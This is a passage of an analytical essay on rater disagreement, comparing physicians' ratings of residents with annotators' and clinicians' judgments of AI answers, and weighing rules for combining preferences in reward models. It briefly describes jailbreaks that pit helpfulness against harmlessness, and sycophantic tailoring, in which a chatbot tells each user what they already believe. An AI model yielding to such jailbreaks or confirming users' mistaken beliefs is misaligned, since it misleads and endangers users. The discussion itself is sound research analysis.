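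Repeating a test under the same conditions could make the effect of those conditions look like a lasting preference. If the same annotators always work an exhausting shift, tiredness could make them lean toward response A both times. Similarly, contrast effects could lead a hospital supervisor used to outstanding residents to consistently rate an average one as weak. Researchers would need to repeat the ratings under different conditions to distinguish these effects from stable differences in judgment.

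Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data of their own on how annotators' choices change. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators concerns people who label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas had far more data for their analysis of HealthBench: 60,896 judgments by the 186 physicians. In this dataset, a case is one AI answer paired with one criterion, and there were 29,511 of them. Their main statistical model was

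$$\text{grade} = \text{average} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{residual}$$

Criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance, physicians for 2.4% and the residual for 81.8%. Because the analysis had no term for the case, the residual combines disagreement about the same answer with real differences between answers.

Two other figures from the study allow a rough separation. Physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so the total variance of a yes-or-no grade is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. If each physician has a probability *p* of passing a certain case, the variance of one grade is *p*(1 − *p*), while two physicians disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The variance within cases is therefore half the rate of pairwise disagreement, which was about 0.22:

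$$\frac{0.22 / 2}{0.177} \approx 0.62$$

So roughly 60% of the variance is disagreement about the same case, and nearly 40% is due to differences between cases:

| Source of variance | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 16% |
| Other differences between cases | 22% |
| Physicians disagree about a case for reasons other than general severity | 60% |

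By this estimate, about a quarter of the residual is not disagreement. General severity accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement that remains, so correcting for strict physicians would barely reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the yes-or-no format may hide some differences between physicians, which could be one reason severity matters much less here than in the clinical exams.

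The 60% still combines lasting reactions to particular cases with occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas use the pathologists' inconsistency to suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. This is a guess from a different task, and they recommend replacing it with the results of a repeat test.

They did find one feature of the prompts related to disagreement. Other physicians had previously labeled some prompts for uncertainty, calling it "reducible" when information was missing or the wording was unclear, and "irreducible" when the medical question had no clear answer.

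| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Physicians thus disagreed more when information was missing, but not when medicine had no clear answer. Perhaps they can easily agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But if a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, one physician may want the AI to ask for it, while another may accept general advice.

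These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also did not test whether physicians agreed more once the prompts included the missing details, so something else about the prompts could be responsible. Disagreement over a prompt with missing information may or may not be stable. A physician who always assumes that the child is over five would give the same grade next month, but one who makes a new assumption each time might not.

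### What repeat ratings add

A small repeat test doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to measure one annotator precisely. Someone who would repeat 68% of their choices in the long run could easily score from about 48% to 88% on 20 items. The results are more useful for estimating how stable the whole group's choices are.

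Without repeat ratings, we can't tell whether even a clear pattern in the disagreement is stable. The physicians whose descriptions of residents fell into two to five groups rated each recording only once, so some descriptions might have fallen into a different group on another day. The large residual in the Taiwanese portfolios is even harder to separate into its sources, because only one supervisor rated each encounter.

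| Data design | Example | What researchers can separate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per item, with many items per rater | The Taiwanese portfolios | General severity, if raters see comparable or overlapping groups of trainees | The quality of one performance, the rater's reaction to it and occasion noise |
| Several raters per item, once each | HealthBench | Differences between items, general severity and the remaining disagreement about each item | Lasting reactions to an item and occasion noise |
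| The same raters rate the same items again | Ko and colleagues' recordings | Lasting reactions and occasion noise | Real preferences or insights, lasting biases and the effects of conditions that stayed the same |
| Raters see the same items after randomly assigned earlier items | The contrast experiments | The effect of the earlier items | Other temporary influences and lasting differences between raters |

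## Telling a legitimate difference from a bias or a mistake

A rating that stays the same for months can still be unfair or wrong. Dr. Osei might give the chest-pain resident a 4 every time because the resident ignores her patients' fear, or because her accent makes her sound uncaring to Osei. An annotator might always prefer answers that recommend antibiotics for a cold. Repeat ratings would show that these views are settled, but not whether anyone should act on them.

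Mistakes about what happened are the easiest to deal with, at least when there is a recording to check. It is much harder to tell whether "she seems cold" describes the resident's work or reflects Osei's prejudice.

### Relevant and irrelevant influences

Kleijer and colleagues propose a distinction based on relevance. A supervisor's subjective judgment is legitimate if it concerns what the rating should measure, such as whether a trainee is ready for more autonomy. It is bias if it comes from something else. They divide bias by its target and by whether the supervisor is aware of it, as these invented examples show:

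| | Explicit (the supervisor is aware of it) | Implicit (the supervisor is not aware of it) |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic (about a group) | Believing that women make worse surgeons | Hearing a pause as caution in one resident and as ignorance in another with a foreign accent |
| Individual (about one person) | Holding an old argument against a resident | Giving a lower score after hearing a colleague's story about the resident |

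Supervisors often cannot explain a judgment that turns out to be sound. In *Bias or legitimate subjectivity in entrustment?*, ten Cate, one of the framework's creators, compares their gut feelings to those of a farmer who can see that a cow is sick but would struggle to explain how he knows. Implicit bias also works without conscious reasons, so asking supervisors to examine their feelings may not reveal whether those feelings reflect sound judgment or bias.

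Kleijer and colleagues call the model "primarily a thought exercise" and say that legitimate subjectivity and bias can't be sharply separated. They offer no procedure for sorting actual ratings. They also describe a case that fits none of the four categories, because the supervisor's reason is neither prejudice nor related to the trainee's competence. The supervisor thinks the trainee is ready to work alone but withholds permission because the head of the department would object.

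Ten Cate hoped that discussion among supervisors would reduce bias and leave the legitimate differences in their impressions. The later paper repeats this idea as speculation. It is plausible for individual bias, since only some supervisors will have heard the story or had the argument. More contact with the trainee may also help. *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback* cites an earlier study in which the effect of hearing about a learner beforehand had disappeared by the fourth encounter.

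Discussion is less likely to remove a bias that everyone shares. Also, if only one supervisor noticed a real weakness, the others may give it no more weight in the discussion than they would give a grudge.

### Looking for bias in trainees' ratings

Kim, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Sex, Race, and Ethnicity Differences Among Residents*, examined the end-of-year ratings of 19,492 second-year residents at 1,754 US programs. About 22% of White residents ranked in the top fifth of their program, compared with 15% of Asian residents and 15% of residents from groups underrepresented in medicine, such as Black and Hispanic residents. After the researchers adjusted for sex and licensing exam scores, the odds of ranking in the top fifth were still about a third lower for both groups than for White residents. Women had slightly higher odds than men (odds ratio 1.12).

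Evidence on gender differences in ratings is mixed. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites a study of 5,049 residents in which women received lower ratings on seven of 25 skills, and a review of nearly 19,000 Canadian assessments that found no significant difference.

These gaps do not prove that raters were biased. The licensing exam tests knowledge, while the ratings also cover communication and professionalism. Kim and colleagues also had no data on how harsh individual raters were. Kakara Anderson, West and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, point out that such gaps can also come from unfair policies or unequal access to learning, problems that better raters would not fix.

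Comparing ratings with a blind test of the same ability gives stronger evidence. *Adoption of Internal Medicine Milestone Ratings and Changes in Bias* (Gray, Lipner and colleagues, 2024) compared medical knowledge ratings with certification exam scores for 59,835 internal medicine residents. Among those who finished between 2008 and 2013, residents from underrepresented groups had knowledge ratings 0.40 standard deviations below those of US-born White residents after adjustment for exam performance. The gap was 0.24 for Asian residents born in the US and 0.36 for those born elsewhere. According to ABIM's *U.S.-Born Black Medical Residents Continue to Face Bias in Medical Education* (2023), this meant that a US-born Black resident whose knowledge was at the 50th percentile would have been rated at the 32nd.

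Among residents who finished in 2015 to 2020, after a new rating system came in, the gaps were below 0.15 for every group except US-born Black residents, whose gap was 0.26. The new system replaced ratings by program directors alone with ratings by committees, which fits ten Cate's hope about pooling. But it also introduced more explicit and detailed scales, which may have made as much difference as the committees. Kim and colleagues found gaps in data from after this change, so the committees had not removed those gaps.

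No blind exam exists for qualities such as warmth, and supervisors are also more likely to disagree about them legitimately. In *Impact of faculty and resident gender on milestone evaluations in anesthesiology residency*, female faculty gave women in their first year of anesthesia training higher scores for professionalism than they gave men (5.31 compared with 4.89). Male faculty's scores for women and men did not differ significantly. Female faculty may have favored women or noticed something that their male colleagues missed, and the scores fit either explanation.

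In an experiment, researchers can keep the performance almost the same and change who gives it. In *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments* (Brown, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025), 163 people who play patients in medical exams rated videos of candidates of different races. The candidates followed scripts written to a failing, borderline or passing standard. At the failing standard, the Black candidate scored a median of one point lower, out of eight, than the white candidate. At the borderline standard, the Black and Chinese candidates scored higher than the white one.

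Only one man played the candidate from each non-white group, so raters may have reacted to his manner rather than his race. If the result does reflect race, the bias lowered some scores and raised others, so a school that compared only average scores could miss it.

### What clinicians prefer in AI answers

Clinicians' choices between AI answers may also depend on things other than medical quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data in which clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to 2 for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers tested how well different features predicted the choice in 5,168 comparisons (5,146 in the breakdown by specialty).

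They measured this with a pseudo-*R*², which is 0 if the features predict no better than a coin flip and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect:

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-*R*² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ("safety") | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness ("surface") | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation, such as sending the user to a doctor | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

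Elhassan and colleagues divide each group's value by the sum of the three, which gives surface features 51.6% and safety 48.3%. But the three values add up to about 1.14, far more than the 0.731 for all the features together, because the groups overlap. Adding the surface features to the safety ones raises the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety features to the surface ones raises it by about 0.14. The rest could belong to either group:

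$$0.731 - 0.180 - 0.143 = 0.408$$

So more than half of what the features explain is shared among them. Clear and complete answers may often also be accurate and harmless. The same clinician also chose the better answer and scored both answers, so some clinicians may have given their favorite high scores on every feature.

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they had scored as worse on safety, doing so in 2.1% of comparisons for accuracy and 4.0% for harmlessness. The two answers had equal accuracy scores in another 37% of comparisons and equal harmlessness scores in another 42%. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is not unsafe, but training a model on such choices may teach it to write longer, more polished answers without making them safer.

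Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable. An answer about chest pain could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the advice to call an ambulance. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists judged 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, in 100 medical cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' recommendations. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores completeness separately from accuracy, and all six models in its error analysis did worse on completeness.

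But a clinician might give a high completeness score to an answer that only looks thorough. Elhassan and colleagues' scale also lists omitting key constraints as a reason for a negative score, so the harmlessness ratings may already reflect some dangerous omissions. Asking clinicians whether an answer leaves out anything the patient needs would be more informative than asking for a general completeness score. Surface features lead by only 0.037, so moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse the result.

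### When physicians and users disagree

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, took 7,034 medical comparisons from public preference datasets and had three physicians judge each pair of answers again. The existing labels mostly reflected the judgments of general users. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees, so the average agreement between two physicians was

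$$0.552 + \frac{0.448}{3} \approx 0.70$$

Individual physicians matched the users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, though users may also have chosen less carefully.

The researchers used the physicians' majority choice as the target. This discarded the users' labels and, on 45% of the pairs, the dissenting physician's vote. An AI model drafted grading criteria to fit each majority choice, and physicians revised them. Training on these criteria raised a small model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. But HealthBench also grades answers against clinical criteria, so the improvement can't show whether the users' preferences deserved some weight.

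The physicians did leave some decisions to users. One principle Lyu and colleagues developed with them is that answers to laypeople should follow the user's instructions on language, format and length.

### Expertise and representation

The case for keeping supervisors' differing judgments is largely that supervisors have medical expertise, know the ward and often the resident, and are responsible for the patients. A paid annotator may lack the expertise, the local knowledge and the responsibility. Clinicians who rate AI answers have the expertise, but they usually don't know the patient or which tests the local hospital can do, and they aren't responsible for what happens next. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when prompts left out important details.

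Annotators may have a different claim to be heard, as representatives of the people an AI system affects. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Evidence can concern either facts or public opinion, which gives four cases:

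| Role | Who should annotate | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who can predict what the developer would say | Someone has misunderstood the developer's standard |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Someone is mistaken, or the fact is uncertain |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Opinion is divided |
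| Authority | A random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept | People with a right to a say want different things |

A supervisor's rating is mainly evidence about the resident, but supervisors also have the authority to refuse to leave a resident alone with a patient. A supervisor who expects the head of the department to object to leaving the resident alone may be entitled to refuse, but a low rating given for that reason would be misleading about the resident's ability.

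According to Coyne, a lone annotator has no authority of this kind. A group can gain some if it is random or representative and the developer consents. Size alone does not ensure that a large, international pool of paid annotators meets these conditions.

Kleijer and colleagues' distinction between relevant and irrelevant influences is harder to apply to annotators than to clinical supervisors. A residency program can define what a rating should measure, and so can say that a resident's accent is irrelevant to how well she ties a knot. If a developer only asks which answer people prefer, it is unclear what would count as irrelevant, so the developer has to specify the question before calling anyone's answer biased.

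Expertise and representation can support different answers. Suppose that three physicians and a representative panel of 100 users compare two answers to each of these prompts:

| Prompt | Physicians | Users |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | All three choose the answer that warns of bleeding | 60 choose the answer that says it is fine |
| "What is a heart murmur?" | Two choose a 400-word answer | 70 choose an 80-word answer, which is also accurate |
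| "My mother is dying and my family wants to hide it from her. Should I tell her?" | All three choose the answer that urges honesty | 55 choose the answer that advises respecting the family's wishes |

The physicians' answer to the ibuprofen question should take precedence because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, however many people think otherwise. The users' vote is still evidence that the misconception is common, so the chatbot may need to explain the danger more clearly.

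The users' judgment should carry more weight than the physicians' on the heart murmur question. Physicians can check that the short answer isn't misleading, but they aren't trained to know how much a stranger wants to read. The vote is only a guide to a sensible default, because the person who asked can always request more detail.

Neither group can fully settle the question about the dying mother. Physicians may know how patients tend to react to such news and what the law lets relatives decide, but medical expertise does not establish how to weigh the mother's right to know against her family's wishes. A representative panel has a stronger claim to judge that, though a vote in one country may be a poor guide for a family in another.

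A representative panel can also be prejudiced. If most of its members thought that daughters should obey the family but sons could decide for themselves, their vote would not make it fair to advise people that way. Coyne accepts that a panel's discretion may need limits, but someone other than the panel would have to set them.

Real answers often combine all these issues. A reply about the dying mother could contain a medical error, be too long and take a side on honesty. Coyne therefore recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators for each. Clinicians could check the facts, users could judge the length, and a representative panel could consider the moral question. Developers would still have to decide which dimension a quality such as completeness belongs to, and much can depend on that choice.

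## What to do when one decision is needed

A residency program can keep every supervisor's comments, and an AI developer can keep every annotator's vote, but both still need a single decision. The program must decide whether a resident may see patients with chest pain unsupervised, and a chatbot must send some reply. Residency programs give the decision to a committee that can discuss the evidence, while AI developers usually build a rule into training.

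### How committees weigh conflicting ratings

Curtis, Kassam and colleagues observed four meetings of two Canadian competence committees and interviewed ten members (*Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, 2023). One member summarized each trainee's file and proposed a status, such as "progressing as expected", which the others could accept or question. Only five of the 28 reviews led to an in-depth discussion. Reviews of weaker trainees took 13 minutes on average, compared with five for the rest.

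Members checked the scores against the written comments instead of simply averaging them, because some supervisors gave a 3 out of 5 to trainees they described as totally independent. Members also knew that trainees tended to request a rating after a case had gone well. One member worried more about trainees who had only 4s and 5s, since they might be avoiding difficult cases. Collecting more ratings would not correct this bias if trainees kept choosing the cases.

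In *Inside Their Minds*, Ryan, Teunissen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 committee members at seven US medical schools to think aloud while they reviewed students' files. Members formed an impression from a summary page, looked for a trend that confirmed it, then tried to explain any ratings that did not fit. They might put a low score down to a bad day, for example. Conflicting ratings rarely changed the first impression.

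Members also trusted senior doctors more than residents, and raters they knew more than strangers. One member could not interpret a score without knowing whether the rater gave everyone the same score. This is an informal version of the statistical correction for strict raters, and it relies on the member's memory. Showing each rater's usual scores next to the new one would give members better evidence than memory.

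The schools also differed in what they looked for. Some members looked for enough evidence that a student was competent, while others looked for signs that a student was not. A student with a nearly empty file would therefore pass only the second kind of review.

Passing residents by default seems to be common. *Making prospective entrustment decisions* reports that most participants presumed trainees were ready to progress unless they saw "red flags", and that participants often lacked data they trusted. *A realist evaluation of prospective entrustment decisions in paediatric residency* (2024) reports that an earlier literature review found the same tendency in decisions about promotion and graduation. Passing by default saves time when most residents are on track, but it means that a supervisor who notices a problem and doesn't record it is effectively supporting promotion.

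How much one worrying comment should count depends on what it describes and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a committee thinks that promoting an unready resident is nine times as bad as holding back a ready one. If *p* is the probability that the resident is unready, the committee should hold her back when

$$9p > 1 - p$$

or when *p* is above 10%. A credible report of a dangerous drug error could push the probability past 10% even if eight other supervisors were satisfied. A complaint about her bedside manner probably would not, though it might still justify some coaching.

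The Canadian evidence gives limited support to ten Cate's hope that discussion would reduce bias. Committee members told Curtis and colleagues that discussion rarely changed their opinion of a trainee's competence, although it could change the status they voted for. One committee rejected a presenter's proposal that was more optimistic than the data supported. But one discussion dwelt on how being held back would affect a trainee's mental health, which is a humane concern but not evidence of readiness.

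Hemmer and Kelly (2017), in *We need to talk*, point out that groups whose members decide independently can outperform any individual, but that group dynamics can lead members to follow one another. Members could protect their independence by each writing down a recommendation before the meeting. ICE Blog's *On the “Defensibility” of Prospective Summative Entrustment Decisions* advises programs to choose members from different clinical sites and shifts, because they will have seen different sides of a resident.

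Committee members may know things about a trainee that are not in the file. According to *The role of previously undocumented data in the assessment of medical trainees*, the ACGME accepts that such knowledge can be useful, whereas Canada's Royal College wants committees to use only what supervisors documented before the meeting. If Dr. Osei had seen the resident ignore frightened patients three times but written it down once, a committee following the Canadian rule would consider only one of the incidents and miss the pattern. However, stories told in a meeting are hard to check. Kleijer and colleagues cite a study in which examiners changed a score that was based on several credible sources after hearing one more anecdote.

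### How reliable written comments are

Committees value faculty's end-of-rotation comments more than any other source, according to *What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop*. Comments can identify the problem behind a low score. In *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency*, one assessor wrote that a resident's discharge medication lists sometimes contained errors. Another wrote that a resident was not at the level of fellow interns. A program can have someone check the medication lists, but the comparison with other interns gives little indication of what to correct.

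In *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva tested whether readers could rank residents from comments alone. The comments came from end-of-rotation reports on two cohorts of first-year internal medicine residents at the University of Toronto. With a full year of comments, the reliability of one reader's ranking was 0.60 for one cohort and 0.73 for the other. Averaging four readers' rankings raised it to 0.85 and 0.91.

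Ginsburg and colleagues also found reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.60 when one reader used comments from only the first three reports on each resident, so programs might be able to identify within months which residents need help.

These figures measure agreement among people who read the same comments, not among the supervisors who wrote them. An unfair comment could lower a resident's rank with all four readers, and adding readers would make the ranking more consistent without making it fairer.

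Comments can also point to a decision that an average score would not. If the committee reads that the chest-pain resident takes efficient histories but ignores patients' fear, it could let her take histories alone and have a supervisor join her for difficult conversations.

### Four rules for choosing an answer

A reward model cannot hold a meeting, so the developer has to decide in advance how to combine different groups' rewards. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask a chatbot how vaccines work are biology students and 40% are other users. Raters from both groups score three possible answers from 0 to 10, and for now a point is worth the same to everyone:

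| Answer | Students (60%) | Other users (40%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a technical account of immune cells | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| B: a one-sentence definition | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| C: a plain explanation with an example | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

Four decision rules give four different results:

| Rule | Choice | Students' score | Other users' score |
|---|---|---|---|
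| Highest average reward | A | 10 | 1 |
| Average minus twice the standard deviation | B | 4 | 4 |
| Max-min, the best outcome for the worst-off group | C | 5 | 8 |
| Choice by the user's group | A for students, C for others | 10 | 8 |

Choosing the answer with the **highest average reward** selects A by 0.2 points and gives 40% of users an explanation they can barely follow. The result also depends on who supplies the ratings, since C would have the higher average if students made up 58% of the raters instead of 60%. Ordinary training on pooled votes would favor C here, because its Borda count is 0.63 compared with 0.57 for A.

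**A penalty for spread.** This rule scores each answer by

$$\text{average} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, B scores 4.0, C about 3.3 and A about −2.4. The chatbot then gives the one-sentence definition, although both groups prefer C to it. A value of λ between about 0.07 and 1.5 would select C, but a developer has no obvious way to know the right value beforehand. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their scores avoids this particular failure, because an answer that everyone prefers cannot do worse on that measure.

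Penalizing spread makes more sense when disagreement signals danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so a response that complies rates well on helpfulness and terribly on harmlessness. Penalizing this spread greatly reduced how often the reward model ranked the jailbroken response higher. Students and other users disagree about the vaccine answers for a harmless reason, so the same penalty only makes the chatbot bland.

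The **max-min** rule picks the answer whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest scores are 1 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so it picks C. Zhang and colleagues list MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal named after the rule, among alternative training objectives. The rule protects other users by giving students a worse answer than they could have had, and it would do so even if other users were 1% of the total. Developers also have to decide which groups count, since splitting the raters into smaller groups could reveal one that hates C.

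Max-min also needs information that choices between answers do not provide. If the developer adds 5 to all the other users' scores, their preferences and the gaps between answers stay the same, and so does the ranking by average. But the lowest group scores become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so max-min switches to A. Max-min therefore requires a score of 5 to mean the same in each group, whereas averaging requires this only of a one-point gain. A Bradley-Terry model trained separately on each group's choices leaves the zero point of that group's scores arbitrary, so the developer has to set it some other way.

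**Choice by the user's group.** Both groups get their favorite answer, for an average of 9.2, and nobody has to compare one group's points with another's. The difficulty is knowing who is asking. If the chatbot guesses the wrong group with probability *e*, a student gets C and another user gets A, and the average becomes

$$0.6(10 - 5e) + 0.4(8 - 7e) = 9.2 - 5.8e$$

With a 20% error rate, the average is still about 8.0, but one in five other users gets the answer they rated 1. Broad traits such as education and politics predicted poorly in the PluriHarms data, so errors could be frequent for questions about values.

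Tailoring also carries a risk that the scores do not measure. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can cover many views across its users and still tell each of them what they already believe. Tailoring does little harm when people differ over how technical an explanation should be. But a chatbot that tailored its facts might confirm a user's mistaken belief that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

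### Giving several answers or asking a question

Developers do not have to limit the chatbot to A, B and C. It could give the plain explanation first and a technical section afterwards. If students scored this combined answer 8 and other users scored it 6, it would average 7.2 and beat all three original answers under each of the first three rules. But it would be longer than either group wants, and some decisions don't allow a combination, such as whether to provide instructions that some raters consider dangerous.

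Alternatively, the chatbot could ask how much biology the user knows. If the extra step lowers each user's score by one point, students end up with 9 and other users with 7, for an average of 8.2. Asking is then better than guessing when the chatbot would guess wrong more than about 17% of the time. For a trivial request, the annoyance could easily outweigh the benefit.

Common tests of chatbots may discourage developers from using this option. Many benchmarks rely on a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a judge named a winner instead of a tie:

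| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when preferences diverged, but not when they diverged strongly. Naming a winner can still be right, because three of four annotators may prefer that answer. But if a benchmark records only wins, a narrow majority counts the same as a unanimous one, and a chatbot that serves the minority loses as badly as one that gives a poor answer.

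Zhang and colleagues then looked at requests that were missing information. The judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. In WildBench, the benchmark they had searched for divisive prompts, they found six unclear requests to which a chatbot had replied with a question, and it lost five of those comparisons. Six cases are very few, and the clarifying responses may have been worse in other ways. Still, a judge that scores only one reply can't take into account the better answer that the question might have led to.

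The judge also favored compliance when annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request. The complying response won 68% of these comparisons and lost 18%. If a developer followed a rule close to max-min and had the chatbot refuse whenever some raters considered a request unsafe, the chatbot would score badly for following that policy.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would end the unfair penalty, but the benchmarks would no longer test how chatbots handle such requests. Developers could move these prompts to a separate test in which a person or a simulated user answers the chatbot's clarifying question and the judge scores the whole conversation.

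### Does keeping disagreement change how a model behaves?

Sorensen and colleagues cite early evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard alignment may narrow the range of a model's answers so that they match the spread of opinion in a population less well. To find out whether it matters how disagreement is handled, researchers need to train models on the same ratings combined in different ways.

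In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. The researchers chose a model without safety filtering, so many responses were offensive. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed in 85% of cases on average.

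The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1:

| Method | What the training data kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | −0.242 |
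| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random choice | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses that everyone rated the same | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement contains a useful safety signal. The result is good evidence against majority voting with so few raters, but weaker evidence for preserving disagreement, because averaging, which also produces a single label per response, did almost as well.

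Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. With two or three raters and five possible scores, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. That would explain why majority voting barely beat picking one rater's score. Averaging uses everyone's score even when no two raters agree.

The versions also differed in size. Keeping all ratings gave 5,475 toxicity scores for 1,761 responses, while averaging, majority voting and random choice gave one score per response. If toxicity ratings conflicted about as often as the others, requiring full consensus left only around 260 responses, so its poor result could come largely from a lack of data. Size does not explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both used the same responses. A fairer test of consensus would train on the same number of examples for every version.

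In a related experiment, Ali and colleagues kept all the ratings but reduced the number of points on the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Even the two-point scale reduced toxicity more than majority voting on the five-point scale. Both experiments suggest that, before training, developers should avoid discarding information about who disagreed or how strongly people felt.

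The choice of raters also made a difference, though a smaller one. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard may favor one group, so this result does not show that White participants were better judges of emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but their judgment could favor one group's standard too.

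Participants also disagreed a good deal within each group. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale like kappa's. Training a model on one group's ratings would still mean combining conflicting views.

### Effects on patients and users

None of these studies reports direct evidence that preserving disagreement improves patients' care or users' outcomes. Curtis and colleagues say that examining the later effects of committees' decisions would have added important insight. Ryan and colleagues studied how members reviewed files, not what happened to the students afterwards. Ali and colleagues' main result is a lower toxicity score, assigned by another AI model, and they did not test whether the people who had disagreed with the majority found the new models more useful.

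A trial in medical education could randomly assign committees to see either average scores alone or every supervisor's scores and comments. Researchers could then compare how often residents later needed closer supervision and how often they made errors that affected patients. Serious errors are rare, so the trial would need many programs and several years.

Testing a chatbot would be quicker. A developer could randomly assign people to a model trained on majority labels or one trained on all the votes, then check whether they understood the answer or completed their task. A short quiz would be enough for the vaccine question. The developer would need to report results for each group of users, because in the overall average a small loss for biology students could cancel out a large gain for other users.
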